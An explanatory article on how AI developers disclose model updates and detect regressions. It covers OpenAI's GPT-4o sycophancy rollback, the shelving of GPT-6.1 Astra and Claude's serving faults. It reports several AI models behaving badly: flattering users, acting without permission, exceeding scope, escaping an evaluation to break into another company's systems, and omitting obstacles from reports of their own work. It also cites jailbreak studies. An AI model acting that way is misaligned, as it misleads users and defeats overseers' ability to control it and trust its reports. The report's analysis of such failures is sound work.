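# How AI developers disclose model updates, and how harmful changes in behaviour are detected

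## What an update changes, and what counts as a regression

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their developers control or rent. People use them through an app or a website, and programmers can also connect other software to the underlying models through an interface called an API. The developer can change the system at any time without the user installing anything. Changes are frequent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public list of changes to the company's models, has five entries for March 2026 alone.

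Developers intend most updates to improve a system, but some make it worse. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Software engineers call a fault introduced by an update a regression. Regressions are harder to identify in AI systems than in ordinary software, partly because so many parts of the system can change and partly because people disagree about what makes a good answer.

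### The parts that can change

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) tuned by training. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The serving system is everything between the weights and the user, and changes to it also alter answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI providers disclose about changes after release, sorts these changes into model, system and surface layers.

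Developers change a model's weights by training it further. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant further to recognise signs of emotional distress, so that ChatGPT would calm such conversations and point people to crisis services. It released this version on 3 October 2025.

The numerical precision of a model's weights can also change. Quantization, a common way to save memory and cost, rounds each weight to a coarser scale, which has only sixteen values at 4 bits. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave 400 jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safety training) to the original and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The original did what the prompt asked in 45.0% of cases and the 4-bit version in 34.8%.

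The system layer includes the system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default tone more conversational. Such edits can go wrong, as in three 2025 incidents involving modified system prompts for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) attributes these incidents to rogue employees or bad updates.

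Safety filters work outside the model and block or alter its inputs or outputs. In August 2026 OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol, then the main model for paying ChatGPT subscribers. In OpenAI's tests, the new Sol performed worse than its predecessor on gore and disallowed sexual content. For the sexual content, OpenAI added a system-level safeguard to prevent graphic erotic text.

Retrieval fetches web pages or documents for the model to draw on. OpenAI reported that the retuned Sol's answers to financial, medical and legal prompts were about 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. It attributed the improvement to better use of the sources the model finds. The figure does not separate the effect of retrieval from that of retraining.

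A router decides which model answers. During 2025, ChatGPT's router moved conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. A user who had picked one model could therefore get an answer from another. In October, OpenAI redirected those conversations to the newly trained GPT-5 Instant.

Reasoning effort sets how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the reasoning effort settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered a third setting, Extended, by accident. Until OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February, users who chose Extended for deeper reasoning got less reasoning than before.

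An update can change the app, which is the outermost part of the system. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from two GPT-5.5 models, and moved writing and code into the chat reply. In October it added Intelligent UI, which gives ChatGPT's answers visuals and interactive elements. Hardware is the lowest layer, and Chauvin and colleagues note that even a different graphics chip or compiler setting can affect outputs.

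### Snapshots, aliases and shared names

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, normally with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, so software that calls the alias gets a new model whenever the provider does this. In March 2025 OpenAI put an improved GPT-4o behind the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to bring the improvements to a dated model some weeks later. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months under the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A snapshot identifier gives users more assurance about which model is running, but they still have to trust the provider. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders check that the weights, system prompt and filters in service match the ones the provider evaluated.

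A chatbot and an API can carry the same model name and behave differently, because the name often refers to a product line. The chatbot may run a different snapshot, and it adds its own system prompt, routing and filters. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned Sol for ChatGPT's Chat experience only, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users, adds new safeguards* (2026). Sol in the API did not change, according to *ChatGPT is now free and unlimited when using GPT-5.6 Luna*, a guide for developers by the software vendor Appwrite. Companies that host other developers' models introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, turns on content filters by default that Abraham and Bucknall did not find in OpenAI's own API.

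Programmers cannot always tell which system an announcement concerns. When OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", a programmer whose API-based product was almost ready to launch asked on the company's forum, in the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, whether the change affected only the app.

### What counts as a behavioural regression

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and behaviour is what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI tested the August 2026 update along these lines, running safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting to capture the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest to find an upper bound on what the system can do.

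A behavioural regression is a change after an update that makes a system behave worse on some quality people care about, whatever happens to its other abilities. Behaviour and capability can move in opposite directions. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared copies of six small open models at several numerical precisions. In nine copies, text quality held roughly steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that checked only quality could well have approved the most extreme case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that gained 8.5 points on a measure of similarity to reference answers while its refusal rate fell by 68 points.

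Random variation can look like a regression. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next without any update. Small disturbances can change replies even when the software always picks the most probable token. Kaya showed this with 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities as the originals. In a test that forced the first words of a compliant reply, between 7% and 35% of the copies' replies matched the original's exactly, and an automated judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. Changes in one direction roughly cancelled changes in the other, so the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points, which is within the range of chance.

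In the 4-bit Llama copy, by contrast, 54 of the 400 jailbreak prompts went from compliance to non-compliance and 13 went the other way. Chance alone would split such changes about evenly, and the surplus of 41 accounts for the ten-point drop in the compliance rate. Establishing a regression therefore requires evidence that a rate has shifted, which a single bad answer (or a screenshot of one) cannot provide.

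An average score can rise even when a new version handles some cases worse than the old one did. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) call these cases "negative flips" in *Test Before You Deploy*. A company whose billing software depends on one of them has a regression, but to show it, the company has to repeat the case often enough to rule out chance. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and they suspected a silent change in the infrastructure. They ran each prompt three to five times, so chance could also explain the failure.

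A change in tone is not in itself a regression if people disagree about which direction is worse. Users complained that GPT-5 felt "colder" than its predecessor, as Asianet Newsable reported from CNBC. After OpenAI made it warmer, a user on the forum objected that "Great question!" was appearing in replies. A rise in factual errors is a regression because nobody wants more of them, even if the developer knowingly accepted the rise in exchange for something else. A published standard can help to settle whether a change is a regression or a matter of taste. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on intended behaviour, said that models should not be sycophantic, and Fortune pointed out in April 2025 that GPT-4o's new personality conflicted with it.

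On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's own safety report. On a set of health questions, the average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. The shorter length is a matter of taste, but factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, and the health score, which adjusts for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A mental-health score fell by about 3 points, and the standard error for the new version was about 1, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

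The update was a regression in accuracy and, if OpenAI's description is correct, reduced sycophancy, though OpenAI's note gave no comparative results for sycophancy. The definition requires a baseline, but it does not require combining the two changes into one overall judgement. The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, so a comparison with that baseline would have shown an improvement in accuracy.

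Whether more refusals are an improvement depends on which requests the model refuses. The 4-bit Llama copy complied with fewer jailbreaks, but when Kaya tried harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks, it refused more of those too. The copy had become more likely to refuse requests in general, and was no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The extra refusals of harmless requests are a regression, and a test with only harmful prompts would have missed them and shown only an improvement.

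OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model better at solving problems but also more flattering. OpenAI announced the update on 25 April, citing enhanced problem-solving in science and mathematics, and recorded on 29 April that it had reverted it because of "overly agreeable responses". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Better mathematics does not offset this behaviour, which a mathematics benchmark cannot detect.

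Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or their interests warrant. It is hard to classify under a definition of regression based on what people care about, because the people affected often like it. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is excellent may rate the answer highly and discover a year later that the plan was poor. OpenAI's remedy in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was to revise how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

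### Silent and logged updates

Outsiders have a better chance of tracing a regression to its cause if they know that something changed. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". Their stricter working definition requires disclosure to link the change to a specific named version and an effective date, and accepts only public documentation, terms of service and standard API access as evidence. "Materially" remains vague, a weakness that Abraham and Bucknall also find in existing rules.

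A logged update is a change that the developer publicly announces, along with its date and the version or component it affects. OpenAI's 22 January 2026 entry on GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt qualifies, although it introduced no new model.

Suppose a developer lowers the default reasoning effort and explains this only in a dialog box that appears when people open the app. Users who see the dialog know about the change, but a researcher without an account does not, and a month later nobody can look the dialog up. The update is silent under the working definition, which concerns what outsiders can trace, even though it would be odd to call the developer secretive.

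A change can also be silent because the developer does not know about it. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025 infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, though at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had not decided to change the model's behaviour, and it could not announce bugs it had not found. The definition has no condition about intent, so the change counts as silent until the developer discovers the fault and publishes an account of it. OpenAI's accidental cut to Extended thinking was also silent at first, and the release notes mention it only in the entry for 4 February, 25 days after it happened. Abraham and Bucknall treat missing disclosure as a gap in public evidence and do not infer misconduct from it.

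A developer can log an update without mentioning the harm it causes. OpenAI's note of 25 April 2025 gave the date, named GPT-4o and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. It did not mention flattery, so readers knew that GPT-4o had changed but not what to look for.

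## How a flattering model passed its launch tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In a short post on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a postmortem on 2 May, it described how it trains and checks updates and what the checks had found for this one. The programmer Simon Willison, who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds accounts from inside the company, drawn from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

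### How training came to favour flattery

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. According to the postmortem, OpenAI usually trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

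Engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update that Monday had a simpler explanation, which was that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Memory's role is less clear. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence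 that it did so broadly. Neither post reports that OpenAI retrained the model with one change left out, so the contribution of each change remains a judgement by the model's developers.

An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a model can answer a request for feedback candidly or with flattery. A quality score, which stands in for the primary signal, gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.70. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones. The total reward is a weighted average of the quality score and the approval rate, and each of two proposed changes moves 15% of the weight from quality to approval.

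| Weight on approval (invented) | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, before the changes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 15%, with either change alone | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 30%, with both changes | 0.74 | 0.76 |

If *w* is the weight on approval, the candid answer scores 0.80 − 0.20*w* and the flattering answer scores 0.70 + 0.20*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.25. Either change alone keeps *w* below 0.25, so an engineer who tests it sees no reason to worry, but the two together raise *w* above 0.25.

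Suppose that training then raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 60%. Average approval rises from 63% to 78%, while average quality falls from 0.79 to 0.74. A team that looks mainly at approval will think it has a much better model. Giving approval less weight would prevent the shift towards flattery, as would a quality score that penalised flattery more heavily. If the two answers differed in quality by 0.30 instead of 0.10, the flattering one would not score higher overall until approval had half the weight. Real training involves many more signals, and the postmortem does not give their weights.

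### What each check measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations, the tests it runs without involving users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April model generally did well on them, including on the tests of behaviour. But no launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

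A test for sycophancy was feasible at the time. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI had begun developing its own.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. A flattering model can harm users with no bad intentions, for instance by encouraging an impulsive decision. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health, though the postmortem gives no separate results for the April model.

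OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. If it had treated a sycophancy test the same way, a bad score would not necessarily have delayed the update. Two further checks, one for severe risks such as cyberattacks and one for weaknesses that hired attackers can find, apply mainly to potentially frontier models and risky new products. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle.

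Expert spot checks came closest to catching the problem. Before each launch, experienced model designers spend time talking to the new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the April model felt slightly off. According to the postmortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the update candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. The remedy depends on whether the team had identified the problem. If it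 had, OpenAI already had a specific warning and needed a procedure that gave it more weight. Otherwise, OpenAI chiefly needed a test for sycophancy.

The A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answer they preferred when they saw two side by side, and their patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the few candidates that had reached this stage because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

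This result was weaker evidence than it appeared. Training had rewarded answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-up ratings, so any tendency of users to reward flattery would have affected both. Adding participants would not have solved this, since it would only have made the estimate of users' approval more precise. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

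OpenAI had good test scores, satisfied users and a vague objection from some of its experts. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". The experts' conversations were the only check well suited to finding a fault that users liked and that no test covered. There was still a case for launching, since expert impressions are subjective and a company that let every feeling of unease stop a release would rarely release anything.

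### The launch, the patch and the rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o was its default model. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that users soon complained about excessive praise. One of them asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

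OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Changing the prompt is quick because it needs no retraining, but it leaves the weights that produced the behaviour in place. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. According to Engadget, every user had the older model by late Tuesday. The faulty version had been in service for up to five days, the last two with the modified prompt.

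The postmortem does not explain why the public disliked a model that the A/B participants had preferred. One possible reason is that the test reported aggregate figures, which can improve even if a minority strongly objects. This would fit with Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Another possible reason is that people take flattery as a personal compliment until they see others post the same praise.

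The rollback removed the latest increase in sycophancy, but the restored model still had the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its posts describe GG as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. If each new version only has to compare well with the previous one, a fault can build up over several updates without any single comparison looking alarming.

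OpenAI also admitted to errors of communication. It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and it had given too little detail in its release notes about what had changed. Altman had posted on 25 April that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and improved its "intelligence and personality", but neither his post nor the release notes contained a warning about flattery. If a developer announces only the changes it expects people to notice, it will say least about the regressions it has failed to anticipate.

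### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

Most of OpenAI's promises concerned its internal procedures, so outsiders can check them only where the company publishes something or its employees talk.

OpenAI's best-documented promise is to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT proactively, whether subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Its release notes for 2026 include changes as small as an edit to a system prompt, and its *Deployment safety* page lists safety reports for several incremental updates.

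Some of the reports disclose specific faults. In the system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Instant was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.1 Instant. It attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and the rest to a regression in some cases involving illicit activity. Sometimes the information comes after the update. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to distressed users on 3 October 2025 and published the safety evaluations 24 days later in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

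OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. In GPT-5's August 2025 system card, it claimed significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy", and in the October 2025 addendum it introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. This suggests OpenAI now measures such behaviour, but not that it does so before every update or that a poor result will stop an update. For instance, OpenAI gave no comparative sycophancy scores in its October 2026 note on the less flattering GPT-6 Luna.

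OpenAI's promises to improve its A/B experiments and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily are harder to verify, because outsiders cannot see the reward weights or the measures that decide an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI was therefore still pursuing daily use after the April incident, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done well. This does not prove that launch decisions still favour flattery.

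OpenAI said that it would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, but evidence of this is missing. To show that it has, the company would have to publish its experts' objections and the decisions it took on them. There is more evidence for the related promise to evaluate how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. These are formal tests of particular behaviours, but they do not cover the whole Model Spec.

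In the postmortem, OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, only for "some cases", in which interested users would try a model before its launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing about seven months later, do not mention such a phase, so it is unclear whether OpenAI introduced one.

The earlier post had promised a choice of default personalities, and by late 2025 users could select options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". These settings do not remove the need to test for sycophancy, since someone who asks for a friendly chatbot has not asked for false praise. OpenAI had also said that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, but it gave no date or method, so there is little to check.

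### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's most consequential promise was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when A/B results looked good. In September 2026 it held back a model because of how the model behaved.

The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. It was the successor to GPT-6 Astra and was supposed to carry out long, complex tasks with little human help. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the safety team found that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or failed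 to tell users accurately what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

As with GPT-4o, the new version had improved in a way that OpenAI wanted. It was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop when it lacks permission. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression.

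This time OpenAI already had formal tests for this kind of behaviour. Earlier in 2026 its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its intended scope. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model exceeded its scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

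A perfect score on one such test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The press accounts do not give GPT-6.1 Astra's score on either test, so they do not show how far it had regressed.

The decision is good evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the company would act differently if it faced the choice of April 2025 again. Acting without permission is a security risk, and OpenAI was under scrutiny over several incidents in which its models had done this. An unpleasant tone would not create the same pressure. The reports also don't mention a successful A/B test or favourable user ratings that the safety team had to overrule. There has therefore been no public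 test of OpenAI's promised willingness to disregard good user metrics, the part of its promise that addressed the GPT-4o mistake most directly.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after it had held back GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, 2026). It launched a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same time. In a safety summary quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of alignment (whether a system acts as people intend), but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI said it was investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

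OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". So does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for an update of 7 October. The deception tests in the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September don't include one with that name. OpenAI may therefore have added the test, or renamed an older one, around the time it was deciding what to do with GPT-6.1.

OpenAI disclosed the fault at launch, as it had promised in 2025 to do for known limitations. But it had given the same fault, a model's inaccurate reporting of its own work, as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, but OpenAI's summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain's published remarks do not include the score a model needs to pass. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that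 GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI had relaxed it.

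## Why serving faults took weeks to find: Claude in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI took three days to conclude that its April 2025 version of GPT-4o was behaving unacceptably. Anthropic took weeks to explain two declines in Claude's performance, one in August and September 2025 and another in March and April 2026. Both were caused by faults in the software that runs the model or in the app around it, not by the model's weights. Most of these faults affected only some requests, so many users saw nothing wrong.

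### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI services. Each kind of chip needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this serving system.

The earliest fault was a routing error. On 5 August 2025 some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, raised the share, and it peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

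About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get a run of poor answers while another got none. The share of misrouted messages peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

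On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

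The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. Claude's serving software picks each token by discarding very improbable candidates and choosing at random among the rest, according to their probabilities. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. In an invented example, the next word is "Paris" with a probability of 90%, "Lyon" with 6% and "Nice" with 4%. If "Paris" is dropped, the software picks "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40%.

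Anthropic had seen something similar in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had found the root cause, a mismatch between calculations at 16-bit and 32-bit precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which turned out to have been hiding the compiler fault. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests a chip processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code there on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

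### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks. It also used canary releases, which apply a change to a small share of traffic first so that faults show before they reach everyone. The evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, it can write a faulty line of code, notice the error, correct it and still pass the test.

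The postmortem does not give the canary results, but a canary release could easily miss two of the faults. The routing error did most of its harm after a later change to load balancing. That change looked harmless on its own, as the separate changes to GPT-4o had. The compiler fault occurred only at certain batch sizes, which a small group's traffic may never produce.

Canary releases also work only if somebody measures the right thing, and a server that returns a fluent but poor answer does not report an error. Outright failures are much easier to count. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records that about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail on 16 June 2026, and that the company posted a notice six minutes later. The misrouting of August 2025 affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak, but the servers still returned answers.

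Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially conversations not submitted as feedback. The limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

Complaints had started in early August, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the increase to that day's load-balancing change. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration.

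Even then, Anthropic disclosed the details in stages. On 9 September its *Model output quality* (2025), a status page entry, listed two faults as resolved and described one as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem of 17 September also reported the corrupted output and the 16% peak.

### How a small share hides a large fault

A fault that ruins half of the answers it touches can be almost invisible in an overall average if it touches few of them. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many requests a comparison of two failure rates needs:

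*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *n* is the number of requests in each group, *p*₁ is the failure rate of the old system and *p*₂ is that of the new one. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so a comparison of two identical systems gives a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the comparison detects a real difference of the given size four times in five.

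Anthropic did not publish failure rates for the misrouted requests, so the rates here are assumed. If a normal request fails 5% of the time and an affected one 50% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.05 + 0.45*f*, where *f* is the share of requests affected.

| Share of requests affected | Overall failure rate (assumed) | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18%, the peak on Bedrock | 5.08% | about 1.1 million |
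| 0.8%, Sonnet 4 from 5 August | 5.36% | about 59,000 |
| 16%, the worst hour on 31 August | 12.2% | about 230 |
| 100%, the faulty servers alone | 50% | about 12 |

Halving the share of requests affected by a fault roughly quadruples the number of test questions needed to detect it, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two failure rates. A benchmark of 500 questions would normally produce about 25 failures, give or take 5 by chance. A fault affecting 16% of requests would add 36 failures, but at 0.8% it would add only about two, which is within the normal variation.

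As the last row shows, an engineer who compares failure rates between types of server needs only about a dozen requests from each type to find the fault, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. Choosing a symptom that a healthy system almost never shows also helps. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters. Thai script hardly ever belongs in an English answer, so a few cases are enough to raise suspicion.

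The formula assumes that requests are independent. Sticky routing made them dependent, so an engineer would learn much less from a thousand requests by ten users than from one request by each of a thousand users. The formula also assumes that test requests take the same path as user requests. If a benchmark runs on a separate, correctly configured server, its affected share is zero, and adding more questions will not reveal the fault.

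Anthropic therefore promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems that serve users, so that test prompts would pass through the same routing and chips as users' requests. Continuous testing increases the number of false alarms. At a 5% significance level, an hourly check will raise about one false alarm a day. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about one every six weeks, but roughly doubles the number of requests needed.

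### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mostly in Claude Code, which reads, edits and runs code on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API was unaffected.

Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen. Its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed with the default.

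On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". The reversal may not have reached everyone that day. According to VentureBeat, Claude Code's public changelog for 7 April listed high effort for business customers, users with API keys and users of several cloud platforms, but not for individual subscribers.

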